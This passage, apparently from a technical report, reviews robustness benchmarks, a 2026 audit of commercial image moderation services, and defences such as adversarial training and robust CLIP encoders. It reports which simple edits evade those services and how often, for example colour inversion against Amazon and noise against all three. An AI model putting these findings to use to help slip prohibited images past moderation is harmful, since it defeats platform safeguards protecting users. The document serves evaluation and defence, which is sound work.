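The table shows results for models trained on L∞ perturbations, the most common choice. The budget is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

| L∞ budget in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against L∞ attacks | Mean score against unforeseen attacks |
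|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Every trained model did better against unforeseen attacks than the untrained one. But raising the training budget from 4 to 16 improved the L∞ score by 17 points and lowered the unforeseen score by almost 5, so a developer who tested only with L∞ attacks would have chosen the model that did worse against unforeseen ones.

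Training on L2 perturbations worked better, with a mean unforeseen score of up to 50.7. Training on L2 and L∞ perturbations together took twice as much computation and raised this only to 50.9. A model trained on L2 perturbations seemed to resist slight warping but not stronger warping.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the benchmark in a 2023 revision of the paper. They provided 19 attacks, chose eight for the main test, and reported plain accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet categories. They also asked people to classify the altered images. People got 91.2% of them right, compared with 95.4% of the originals, so the content was usually still recognizable. The exception was an attack that imitates a glitching screen. People got only 80.2% of those images right and marked 16% as corrupted or ambiguous, so some of the models' errors on that attack would not count as evasions.

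In the revision, Kaufmann and colleagues directly compared average and worst-case tests. They ran the eight attacks on six versions of the network ResNet-50, with both random and optimised settings. They compared the results with each version's mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C, where lower is better. AugMix, DeepAugment and Mixup are ways of varying the training images without computing perturbations.

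| Version of ResNet-50 | mCE | Accuracy, random settings | Accuracy, optimised settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2% | 3.0% |
| Mixup | 69.2 | 59.9% | 4.8% |
| Trained on L2 perturbations | 89.0 | 43.2% | 13.9% |
| Trained on L∞ perturbations | 85.1 | 40.6% | 10.0% |

The two versions that did worst on both average tests did best against optimised settings. Someone choosing the model with the best average scores would have picked DeepAugment, which classified only 3% of the images correctly under attack.

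This reversal arose partly because training on perturbations had lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 76.1% to about 55%, which also lowered the average scores. With random settings, the standard version lost about 27% of the answers it had got right on unaltered images, the L2 version about 23% and the L∞ version about 26%. By this measure, which is closer to an attack success rate, the three were nearly equal. With optimised settings, the standard version lost 98% of its correct answers and the L2 version lost 75%. The average test's main fault was therefore missing a large difference between these two versions, rather than favouring the wrong one.

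The benchmark's score also understates the danger from an attacker who can choose among attacks, because it averages over them. ConvNeXt-V2-large averaged 19.2% accuracy over the eight attacks but scored 0% against the JPEG attack, so an attacker who used only that one would always succeed. The best model, DINOv2, averaged 27.7% and scored 14.2% against the attack it handled worst.

Even these figures may be too high. DINOv2 kept 15.3% accuracy against PGD with an L∞ budget of four steps, but 0% against AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks. The benchmark's eight attacks all rely on PGD, so they may have missed errors in DINOv2 as well.

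An attacker without access to the model is much less successful. A small vision transformer, a common design for image encoders, classified 78.5% of unaltered images correctly and 69.2% under the eight attacks with random settings. Its accuracy was 60.0% when the researchers computed the settings on a different network, and 6.5% when they computed them on the model itself. In another comparison, a random search with 1,000 tries per image left accuracy at 74.1%, while a gradient search reduced it to 7.2%. If every image had even a 1% chance of being misclassified on each try, the random search would have succeeded on nearly all of them, so this is further evidence that failures cluster.

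### Shifted images and new attacks

In *OODRobustBench* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues took models that resist optimised perturbations within one budget and measured how much of that resistance remained when the images or the attacks changed. They ran about 60,700 evaluations on 706 models, using CIFAR-10's small photographs and ImageNet.

One set of tests changed the images, using the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions and several collections of new photographs, and then applied the type of attack each model had been trained to resist. The other set kept the original images and used six unforeseen attacks. Two of these allowed larger changes or measured the size of the change differently, two limited the change by an estimate of how different the images look to people, one recoloured the image and one warped it.

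Average robust accuracy fell in every case:

| Models trained on | Fall on shifted images | Fall under new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ perturbations | 18 points | 18 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 perturbations | 20 points | 42 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ perturbations | 27 points | 22 points |

Some losses were much larger than average. One training method lost 46 points of robust accuracy on images with Gaussian noise, while the average loss was 9.

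Li and colleagues also found that robustness in familiar conditions predicted robustness on most kinds of shifted images, with a straight line explaining over 90% of the variation between models. Robustness under one limit on pixel changes also predicted robustness under another. Models that resisted small pixel changes tended to resist recolouring too, but resistance to pixel changes had almost no relation to robustness against warping or against one of the two attacks based on visual similarity.

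If the linear trends continued, a future ImageNet model with perfect robustness in familiar conditions would have a robust accuracy of only 43% on shifted images and 52% against new attacks. Forecasting this far beyond the data is speculative, and a new training method could break the trends. But the forecast suggests that developers can't expect to make models robust to shifted images and new attacks just by improving their robustness in familiar conditions.

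The clearest evidence that a model can do well on shifted images and still fail under attack comes from two models near the top of a public ranking for accuracy on corrupted images. CARD-Deck, which ranked first, classified 83.5% of the shifted CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 64.6% for a basic model trained on L∞ perturbations. Under attacks limited to the usual small perturbations, CARD-Deck's accuracy was 1.0% and the basic model's was 49.4%. Against the six new attacks, CARD-Deck got no images right, while the basic model averaged 27.9%. The other model, PLAT, also did well on shifted images and had almost no robustness to either kind of attack.

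An insecure classifier can therefore get an excellent score on out-of-distribution perturbations. This seems to conflict with Ford and colleagues' finding that noise robustness and small-budget robustness improve together, but the difference may come from how the developers achieved the score. Training on optimised perturbations often also improves accuracy on corrupted images, but training specifically to do well on corrupted images need not improve anything else. A good score is thus weaker evidence of security if the developer was aiming for it.

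These results all predate 2025, but newer work also finds that results depend on the test. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports on 1,440 training configurations, built from 40 pretrained networks and six image datasets. The researchers trained every model to resist L∞ perturbations and tested it on other pixel budgets and on common corruptions. Convolutional networks often did best, even though developers increasingly prefer newer architectures. The study also found that adjusting the whole network worked better overall than training only the last layer, the low-compute method behind many image safety classifiers.

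The same study supports testing with a varied set of alterations. It cites research that found a weak link between robustness to artificial corruptions and robustness to natural changes, but a much stronger one when the test included a broad range of corruptions.

A claim of robustness to "unseen" attacks can also be narrower than it sounds. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) describes a defence that tries to remove perturbations before classification, and reports 65.1% and 73.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against two attacks it had not prepared for. Both attacks limit the size of the pixel changes but measure that size differently. Robustness usually carries over between such limits and often does not extend to warping, so these results are encouraging for other small perturbations but give little evidence of how the defence would handle a sender who distorts or covers the picture.

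None of these benchmarks tests an image safety classifier. Their models choose among 10, 100 or 1,000 everyday categories, and mistaking one breed of dog for another can count as an error. To evade a safety classifier, an attacker must get it to label a prohibited image as safe, which may be harder or easier than causing the errors these benchmarks count. The benchmarks are therefore better evidence of how results on different tests relate than of how often evasion would succeed.

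### Broad tests and adaptive attacks

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) urged researchers to look beyond small perturbations and study attacks that people can see or that defenders do not know about in advance. One of their examples is a copyright filter, whose designers cannot assume that uploaders will make only tiny changes, because uploaders may rotate an image or distort it in some new way. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that simplified problems help research progress, but warn against focusing too heavily on any one of them. They also suggest that research on deliberate attacks and on rare accidents might eventually merge, since systems built for the worst case may also handle unusual events better.

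Others would object that only adaptive attacks measure security, because a real attacker responds to the defence. A good result against a weaker attack may mean only that the tester did not search hard enough for one that works. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, warned that evaluation errors often make models look more robust than they are. Their public ranking uses AutoAttack for this reason, and they invite adaptive attacks in case developers tune their defences to AutoAttack. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) credits AutoAttack with exposing inflated claims across the field. A fixed set of altered images is even easier to tune for, because a developer can train on the same alterations.

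This objection is right about how hard a test should search, but it doesn't settle which alterations the test should cover. An adaptive attack confined to a small L∞ budget would have favoured the models in Kang and colleagues' study that did worse against unforeseen attacks. A broad test with random settings would have missed most of the errors that gradient searches found in Kaufmann and colleagues' study. The most informative test would search adaptively through a broad range of alterations and have people check that the content survives. ImageNet-UA comes closer to this than ImageNet-C or the usual small-budget tests, but its attacks don't adapt to particular defences.

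An adaptive test takes a lot of work, and it assumes a more capable attacker than many platforms face. A fixed test is a reasonable model of someone who applies a familiar editing trick, gets little feedback and moves on to the next picture. The advertisers on Chinese social networks appear to have worked roughly this way. Operators can therefore start with the fixed test, which takes less work, since any failure on a usable copy is enough to show that the classifier can be evaded. They can save adaptive attacks for the classifiers that pass.

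## Measured evasion of deployed services

Amazon, Google and OpenAI sell or give away image moderation services without publishing the models behind them. Outsiders can still submit a picture and an altered copy, then compare the two answers to measure how easily a service fails. In July 2026, *Old Tricks, New Models* reported an audit that used this method on all three companies' services and made about 600,000 queries.

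Researchers at the universities of Luxembourg and Padua carried out the audit. Two of them had worked on the DUMB studies, where simple alterations sometimes did better than optimised attacks. They chose seven ordinary editing operations: two kinds of blur, two kinds of noise, conversion to greyscale, inverted colours (as in a photographic negative) and swapped colour channels.

### Counting evasions from answers alone

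The audit's main measure is the attack success rate, the share of initially flagged images that pass after an alteration. The researchers used each service's own first answer to decide which images count. They ignored the labels that came with their image collections because a service's policy may differ from the labellers'.

Greyscale, inversion and channel swapping are fixed operations, so each produces one altered copy per image and the evasion rate is easy to calculate. Blur and noise come in many strengths, and the strongest can destroy the content. Their strengths also have different units, so there is no natural way to compare an amount of blur with an amount of noise.

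The audit deals with both problems by setting a minimum similarity between the altered copy and the original. For each image and alteration, the researchers took the strongest version they had made that was still above the minimum and checked whether the service passed it. They repeated this for a range of minimums. Separately, they recorded the lowest strength at which a flagged image passed.

These measures can disagree about the same picture. Here is an invented example of one flagged image and five strengths of noise:

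| Strength | Similarity to the original | Service's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | flagged |
| 2 | 0.86 | passes |
| 3 | 0.74 | flagged |
| 4 | 0.63 | flagged |
| 5 | 0.41 | passes |

With a floor of 0.6, the audit's rule selects strength 4 and counts the attack as a failure. The least severity is 2, so an attacker who tried every strength would evade the service at that strength, with a much cleaner picture. The success rates with a floor therefore apply to an attacker who makes a single copy at a set level of damage, and one who tries several strengths will do at least as well.

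### How MS-SSIM measures similarity

The audit's measure of similarity is the multi-scale structural similarity index, or MS-SSIM, which Wang, Simoncelli and Bovik, in *Multi-Scale Structural Similarity for Image Quality Assessment*, introduced in 2003. It builds on an earlier index, SSIM, which compares two images one small window at a time. Let x be a window of the original and y the same window of the altered copy, with mean brightnesses μx and μy, standard deviations σx and σy, and covariance σxy. Leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero, the index is:

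SSIM = [2μxμy ÷ (μx² + μy²)] × [2σxσy ÷ (σx² + σy²)] × [σxy ÷ (σxσy)]

The three brackets compare brightness, contrast and structure. The structure term is the correlation between the two windows, so it is high when light and dark fall in the same places. Identical windows score 1, and the score for the whole image is the average over all windows.

A single comparison at full size gives too much weight to details that a viewer may not notice from a normal distance. MS-SSIM therefore shrinks both images to half their width and height, compares them again, and repeats this until it has five scales. If qⱼ is contrast times structure at scale j, with scale 1 the full-size image, and l₅ is the brightness term at the smallest scale, then:

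MS-SSIM = l₅^0.133 × q₁^0.045 × q₂^0.286 × q₃^0.300 × q₄^0.236 × q₅^0.133

The exponents give some scales much more weight than others. Suppose q falls from 1 to 0.2 at one scale and stays at 1 at the rest. If this happens at full size, the final score is 0.2^0.045, or 0.93. If it happens at the third scale, where the image is a quarter of its original width, the score is 0.2^0.300, or 0.62. Fine noise does most of its damage at full size, because shrinking the image averages neighbouring pixels, which cancels much of the noise. An image can therefore contain a good deal of grain and still meet a minimum MS-SSIM score.

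### Three services and 1,000 pornographic pictures

The audit compared the three services on 1,000 pictures from LSPD, a large research collection of pornography. Amazon flagged 962 of the unaltered pictures, Google 985 and OpenAI 912. Multiplying the published percentages by these totals gives the number of pictures that passed after each fixed alteration:

| Service | Flagged when unaltered | Greyscale | Swapped channels | Inverted colours |
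|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | 962 | 17 (1.77%) | 30 (3.12%) | 423 (43.97%) |
| Google Cloud SafeSearch | 985 | 11 (1.12%) | 8 (0.81%) | 62 (6.29%) |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 912 | 38 (4.17%) | 12 (1.32%) | 74 (8.11%) |

Amazon's result for inverted colours is by far the worst. With about 900 pictures for each service, chance could explain the difference between OpenAI's 8.11% and Google's 6.29%, but not the gap between either of them and Amazon.

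The reversal of light and dark is a more likely cause of Amazon's errors on inverted pictures than the strange colours. Greyscale removes skin colour and channel swapping makes it wrong, yet Amazon's service still caught about 97% or more of those pictures. Only inversion turns light areas dark and dark areas light. A model trained on web pictures would also have seen many black-and-white photographs but few negatives, which are rare on the web. Amazon has not disclosed enough about its model for outsiders to check this.

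The success rate does not show how many pictures each service missed before any alteration. OpenAI's service let through 88 of the 1,000 unaltered pictures, Amazon's 38 and Google's 15. Someone who could submit either the original or its negative would get 461 of the 1,000 pictures past Amazon (38 + 423), 162 past OpenAI and 77 past Google. More than half of the 162 pictures for OpenAI were ones its service missed unaltered.

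The three fixed alterations succeed against OpenAI 4.5% of the time on average, but an attacker who tries all three on each picture gets more pictures through. Against OpenAI, 74 pictures passed when inverted, 38 in greyscale and 12 with channels swapped. The attacker's success rate is therefore between 8.11%, if the 74 include all the others, and 13.6% (124 pictures), if no picture passed in more than one version. That is about two to three times the average. The same calculation gives 44.0% to 48.9% for Amazon, against an average of 16.3%, and 6.3% to 8.2% for Google, against 2.7%.

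A user could realistically try all three on OpenAI's service, which is free to anyone with a developer account. A website that relies on the service might limit how many pictures a user can upload, but the user can still query the service outside that website.

Noise evaded the services more often than any fixed alteration. At a similarity floor of 0.6, salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, got 45.53% of flagged pictures past Amazon (438 pictures), 31.68% past Google (312) and 30.37% past OpenAI (277). That is five times as many pictures as inversion got past Google, and nearly four times as many as it got past OpenAI. Lowering the floor, which allows stronger noise and blur, raised the success rates.

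### Would people still recognise the pictures?

Evasion requires the content to stay usable. *Old Tricks, New Models* describes the altered images as recognisable to people, but the researchers did not test this with viewers. The claim is easy to believe for the fixed alterations. Most people can tell what a greyscale photograph shows, and explicit content is usually still obvious in a negative, though a face may be harder to identify. For blur and noise, the similarity floor has to substitute for human judgement.

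Wang and colleagues designed MS-SSIM to predict how good a picture looks. To set the exponents, they had eight people, including one of the authors, compare distorted versions of ten small greyscale images and pick out those of equal quality. They then tested the index on 344 compressed photographs, each rated by 13 to 25 viewers. Its scores had a correlation of 0.969 with the ratings, compared with 0.963 for the best single-scale version, so it is a good measure of the quality of compressed photographs. However, it was not designed to measure whether an altered picture still shows the same thing, which can be true even when the picture looks terrible.

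Inverted colours show the difference. Inversion leaves the contrast of each window unchanged but reverses the pattern of light and dark, so the correlation in the structure term is −1. By this measure, a negative is about as unlike the original as a picture can be, and it would fail any positive floor. The audit applied no floor to the three fixed alterations. A floor would have excluded the 423 pictures that got past Amazon, although people could still recognise them.

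The index can also err the other way, by staying high when an alteration hides the prohibited content. If a black box covers the 2% of a picture that makes it prohibited, nearly every window stays identical and the score remains far above the floor of 0.6. A service would be right to pass the covered picture, but a test that relied on the floor would count this as an evasion. This does not affect the audit's results, because none of its alterations covers part of the image, but it would affect a test that used the same floor with stickers or censor bars.

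The audit's similarity floor of 0.6 allows pictures that are less like their originals than any in Wang and colleagues' test. The scores in their plot run from about 0.7 to 1, although the photographs ranged from perfect copies to highly distorted ones. The audit treats success at this level as proof that evasion does not require destroying the image, which is probably true. But a score of 0.6 does not mean that 60% of the content survives, and some of the 277 noisy pictures that passed OpenAI's filter may have been too damaged to be of use.

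Researchers could settle this cheaply by asking people to label a few hundred of the altered pictures, as Kaufmann and colleagues did for their benchmark of everyday objects. They could then directly count the usable pictures that passed, without having to decide where to set the floor.

### What happens without a floor

In the audit's tests of least severity, the researchers set no minimum image quality. They kept increasing the strength of each alteration and counted the pictures that OpenAI's service passed at any point. All 912 flagged pictures eventually passed with Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The count was 908 with salt-and-pepper noise, 813 with Gaussian blur and 784 with box blur.

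These totals alone provide almost no information about security, because a service should pass a picture that noise has reduced to static. The 100% result for Gaussian noise could mean that the service is very fragile, or only that the researchers' strongest noise was very strong.

The strength at which each picture first passed is more informative. For both kinds of noise, the median was around 0.4 of the maximum the researchers tried, and some pictures passed at very low strengths. But this number depends on the maximum. If the researchers had doubled it, the same pictures would have first passed at the same strengths, but the median would have been about 0.2. The medians also leave out pictures that never passed, which makes the attacks look more effective than they were, especially for box blur, where 14% of pictures never passed at any strength tested.

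A better figure would be each picture's similarity to its original when it first passed. This would not depend on the range of strengths, and would separate pictures that passed with light grain from those that passed only once they had become static. The researchers had both the decisions and the similarity scores but reported the two analyses separately.

### OpenAI's service on other kinds of picture

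Querying paid services hundreds of thousands of times is expensive, so the audit tested only OpenAI's free service on its other two collections. One was the part of *UnsafeBench* that covers sexual content, violence and self-harm. The other was Hateful Memes, a set of 11,605 pictures with text on them that Meta published in 2020 for research on hate speech. The last column gives the range for an attacker who can choose among the three fixed alterations.

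| Collection | Flagged when unaltered | Greyscale | Swapped channels | Inverted colours | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPD | 912 of 1,000 | 38 (4.17%) | 12 (1.32%) | 74 (8.11%) | 8.1–13.6% |
| UnsafeBench | 704 of 3,010 | 115 (16.34%) | 119 (16.90%) | 244 (34.66%) | 34.7–67.9% |
| Hateful Memes | 1,337 of 11,605 | 182 (13.61%) | 189 (14.14%) | 287 (21.47%) | 21.5–49.2% |

Swapping the colour channels hardly affected detection of the pornographic pictures, but it got about one in six of the flagged *UnsafeBench* pictures past the service. An operator who had tested the service only on pornography would have badly underestimated the risk for other content.

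Some of this difference may come from how close the pictures' scores were to the threshold. LSPD consists largely of blatant material, and the service flagged nine in ten of its pictures. The *UnsafeBench* selection includes many safe and borderline pictures, and the service flagged fewer than a quarter. The audit did not report the scores of the unaltered pictures, which would have made this easy to check. It also lacks a control, such as saving each picture again without altering it, to show how many decisions would change anyway.

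Within *UnsafeBench*, self-harm pictures were consistently the easiest to get through, followed by sexual ones. Violent pictures were the hardest at most of the similarity floors. These comparisons average over all seven alterations, so they do not show how often an attacker would succeed by picking the best alteration for each category. The self-harm result is still a particular concern for services for young people.

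The audit's results for Hateful Memes show that decisions about captioned pictures are unstable, but they do not measure how well OpenAI's service detects hateful memes, altered or not. The researchers present the results as evidence about content whose meaning depends on text and picture together. However, the service checks only text for hate and harassment, and they submitted each meme as an image without separate text. The service must have flagged the 1,337 memes for something else, such as violence or sexual content. The researchers left the hate category out of *UnsafeBench* for this reason.

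### Thresholds, false alarms and other models

OpenAI's service returns a yes-or-no flag, but the other two do not, so the researchers had to decide what counted as flagged. For Amazon, they counted a picture as flagged if the service returned any moderation label. By default, the service returns only labels with at least 50% confidence, according to the *ModerationLabel* page of AWS's developer documentation, and the audit mentions no other setting. An operator who set a lower threshold would catch more of the altered pictures. But many operators would not block a picture for every label. A picture that kept a mild label but lost an explicit one still counted as caught, so for a platform that blocks only explicit nudity, Amazon's 43.97% may be too low.

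Google's service rates each category on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and the audit counted the top two levels as flagged. A picture that dropped from "likely" to "possible" therefore counted as an evasion, although a cautious platform might still send it to a reviewer. The differences in evasion rates between services partly reflect these cut-offs.

The audit did not test altered copies of harmless pictures, so it did not measure how often the alterations cause false alarms. A service could reduce its attack success rate to zero by flagging every negative and every noisy photograph, but it would be useless to anyone whose users post either. Google's service flagged the most unaltered pornography and was the hardest to evade with inverted colours. It may be better at detecting pornography, or it may flag more pictures of every kind. OpenAI's service passed 2,306 of the unaltered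 *UnsafeBench* pictures, and applying the same alterations to those would have shown how many became false alarms.

The audit's aim was to find out whether services built on large general-purpose models are more robust than older classifiers. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes omni-moderation as based on GPT-4o, then the company's main model. Amazon and Google have not said enough about their designs to classify them. The audit therefore covered one service known to use a large model and two of unknown type, with no known older classifier for comparison, so its results cannot show whether a large model improves robustness. They do justify the audit's conclusions that such a model does not by itself make moderation secure and that operators should use these services as one layer among several.

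The researchers also did not test models with public weights. They name LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2, two vision-language models built for moderation, as obvious candidates, and explain that running them requires suitable hardware. Qu and colleagues tested seven open classifiers, but their random noise was too faint to see and their other attacks used gradients. An operator choosing between a commercial service and running its own model therefore has no direct comparison of how the two handle the same visible alterations.

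The seven alterations are also a narrow selection. The audit includes noise and blur, which are among the tricks that advertisers used on Chinese social networks, but not rotation, cropping or overlaid objects. An attacker with a full range of editing tools could succeed considerably more often.

### Replies and earlier tests

None of the three companies appears to have replied publicly to the audit, and no other group appears to have repeated it. An exact repeat may already be impossible, because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its service and the same pictures could get different results today.

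The closest thing to an independent check dates from 2019, when Li and colleagues, whose attacks on five cloud providers are described above, also tried simple image processing on Amazon's and Google's services. They too counted only pictures that a service flagged when unaltered, which for pornography left 90 of their 100 pictures for Google and 84 for Amazon. Their simple alterations reached a success rate of 100% on every service, and the companies acknowledged the weaknesses when told of them.

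That 100% has the same flaw as the 2026 totals without a floor. For noise and brightness, Li and colleagues raised the strength until the attack succeeded. They measured the quality of the pictures afterwards but kept the badly damaged ones in the count. The two studies therefore cannot show whether the services have become harder to evade. They do agree that greyscale does little, and that finding does not depend on a floor. Greyscale had only a slight effect on Google's service in 2019, and it got just 11 of 985 pictures through in 2026.

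### Meta's detector of AI-made images

Another test from July 2026 produced an even higher failure rate, but on a different task. Meta had just released an image generator, Muse Image, and a preview of a tool that identifies the generator's pictures. For *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped*, Reuters reporters Vyas and Davis (2026) generated 40 pictures and submitted them to the tool, which recognised all 40. They then cropped each picture to between a third and a half of its original size. The tool failed to recognise 22 of the cropped versions (55%).

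Meta had advertised the tool as working on cropped pictures. The company told Reuters that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal it looks for. Because the sample had only 40 pictures, the true failure rate for crops like these could be from about 40% to 70%.

AI or Not, which sells a competing detector, got a similar result. Meta's tool recognised 101 of 103 untouched pictures but only 36 of 102 cropped ones. Among the cropped pictures, it recognised 5 of 52 landscapes and other scenes, compared with 31 of 50 pictures of people, food and objects.

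The signal is an invisible watermark called Content Seal, which Meta's generator embeds in the pixels of every picture it makes. The tool checks only for this watermark, so it should return a positive result for a generated photograph of a beach but not for a real photograph of a murder. An image safety classifier, by contrast, should flag prohibited content whether a camera or a generator produced it.

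The failures therefore have different causes and remedies. If a crop removes the watermark, no improvement to the detector can recover it. Meta would have to change how its generator embeds the mark, which would not help with pictures already in circulation. When a classifier passes a noisy picture that people can still recognise, the evidence is still there, so a better classifier could in principle catch it. Because the failures differ, the 55% cannot be used to estimate how often Meta's moderation would miss a cropped picture of something prohibited.

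AI or Not's own detector checks the picture itself for signs of AI generation, and the company reports that it flagged 100 of the 102 cropped pictures. But every picture in the test was AI-generated, so a detector that flags every picture it is given would have flagged all 102.

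## Ways to make the classifier itself more robust

Developers can help a classifier recognise altered pictures by training the model differently or by processing each picture before the model scores it. Most of these defences are supported only by test results. One kind has a mathematical proof, but the proof covers only very small changes.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, θ, to lower its average loss on labelled images. Adversarial training lowers the average loss after the worst allowed change to each image:

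min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's search for a damaging change δ, which the developer approximates by running a few steps of PGD on every training image. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered copies.

The linear classifier from earlier sections shows why this costs accuracy. Let mᵢ be the distance, in input i, between the average prohibited image and the midpoint between the two classes. If its weight has the right sign, input i adds |wᵢ| × |mᵢ| to the evidence on average, and the worst change takes away |wᵢ| × ε. That leaves:

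|wᵢ| × (|mᵢ| − ε)

An input with |mᵢ| below ε helps on unaltered images but does more harm than good under attack, so adversarial training pushes its weight towards zero. This makes the classifier harder to fool but less accurate on unaltered images, because it loses many weak clues.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured how much accuracy on unaltered images the 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench, the public ranking described earlier, lose compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The last column below gives the average loss. The other figures describe the leading model on each collection, with budgets in steps out of 255.

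| Collection and L∞ budget | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Average cost of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | 73.7% | 93.7% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps | 42.7% | 75.2% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4 steps | 62.1% | 78.8% | 8.5 points |

On RobustBench, an ordinary network correctly classifies 94.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images but none under attack. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 model classified 44.0% correctly under attack. Progress has slowed, and in April 2026 the top-ranked CIFAR-10 model was still one from 2024.

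The average accuracy losses for the two CIFAR collections are approximate because many of the robust architectures have no published accuracy without adversarial training. For ImageNet, Bunzel could match all 30 models exactly with counterparts trained without it, and the changes in accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 20.5.

Adversarial training also takes a lot of compute. With ten PGD steps per image, each training step takes about nine times as much compute as usual, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The method works better with more data and larger models, but these increase the compute further. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) points to gains from 50 million extra images on CIFAR-10 and from larger networks on ImageNet.

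### The remaining gap

Bartoldson and colleagues trained the leading CIFAR-10 model on 300 million synthetic images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They also fitted formulas that predict robustness from the size of the model and the number and quality of its training images. The formulas suggest that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations. That is up to a billion times as many as the leading model used, and would take 25,000 of the best chips of the time about 3,000 years. Extrapolating this far is speculative, especially since the formulas are based on one type of network and images of 32 by 32 pixels. Still, the estimate makes a much larger version of the same method seem unlikely to be worthwhile.

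Part of the gap comes from the test. Three of the researchers, along with GPT-4, labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the best model had got wrong. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object. In 39% of those, most of the labellers saw the same wrong object as the model. Excluding the 727 images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

Such changes would not count as evasion, because the altered image no longer shows the content. However, the study was small, and the developers judged their own model's errors.

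Closing the gap for small changes to an image would still leave other ways to fool the model. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four of the strongest robust ImageNet models and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two of the models would label it differently. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each model matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to set it against another model.

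The design guarantees that those figures average 50%, because exactly one of the two models must match each choice. A better test used 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. A model can therefore resist small changes and still misread pictures that most people read the same way.

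In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation for why small changes can fool a classifier. They studied the set of all images that a model confidently assigns to a given label. For CLIP, this set extends in more than 135,000 of the 150,528 possible directions, whereas real photographs of one kind of subject vary in only about 20. A caption of random letters produced a set just as large as a meaningful caption. If a set extends in nearly every direction, almost any picture is close to some part of it, so a small change is enough to move the picture inside.

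Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets were more robust, but even the most robust had sets far larger than the variation in real photographs. This correlation is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because adversarial training could shrink the sets and improve robustness for separate reasons.

### Robust encoders

Many image safety classifiers use CLIP as their encoder, so a more robust CLIP could improve all of them. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested this on pornographic pictures. Their best method trains a new encoder, e, to minimise:

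max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖e_original(x) − e(x + δ)‖²

The new encoder learns to give an altered image nearly the same embedding that the original CLIP gave the unaltered one. This requires no labels or prohibited pictures. The researchers needed only two passes through ImageNet, with a budget of four steps. Because the embeddings stay similar, a developer can replace the old encoder with the new one in an existing system.

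For the test, the researchers collected 500 neutral, 500 suggestive and 500 pornographic reference pictures. They gave each new picture the label of the reference picture with the most similar embedding. The attack altered pornographic pictures by up to eight steps to bring their embeddings closer to those of neutral ones. It used the encoder's gradients but not the reference pictures, so the attacker had only partial knowledge of the system.

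| Encoder | Labelled pornographic, unaltered | Labelled pornographic, attacked | Labelled neutral, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% | 89.0% |
| DreamSim, which combines three encoders | 95.6% | 5.4% | 84.0% |
| CLIP with adversarial training on ImageNet labels | 79.0% | 70.4% | 8.2% |
| CLIP with the label-free method above | 92.2% | 75.0% | 18.6% |

The label-free encoder detected unaltered pornographic pictures as well as ordinary CLIP did, and it kept most of that ability under attack. It had a modest drawback, labelling 7.2% of neutral pictures pornographic, compared with 4.0% for ordinary CLIP. Training on ImageNet labels was riskier because, with a different CLIP architecture, it produced an encoder that caught only 32.2% of unaltered pornographic pictures.

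The attack was not as strong as it could have been. Against the encoder trained on ImageNet labels, it had the opposite of the intended effect, reducing the share of pornographic pictures called neutral from 9.8% to 8.2%. It was more effective against the label-free encoder, but an attacker who also had the reference pictures could target them directly, so the 75.0% would probably be lower against an attacker with full knowledge.

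Croce and colleagues also attacked LAION's NSFW_Detector, which Qu and colleagues tested. LAION had used it to remove 176 million images from its largest dataset. The researchers left the suggestive group out of this test.

| Detector | Neutral pictures passed, unaltered | Pornographic pictures caught, unaltered | Pornographic pictures caught, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 98.2% | 99.6% | 28.2% |
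| Robust label-free CLIP | 92.2% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| Flag if either one does | 89.6% | 99.8% | 91.0% |

The 28.2% figure applies to an attacker who has CLIP but not the small classifier LAION trained on top of it. In a white-box test, where the attacker had access to the complete detector, the detector caught none of the attacked pictures.

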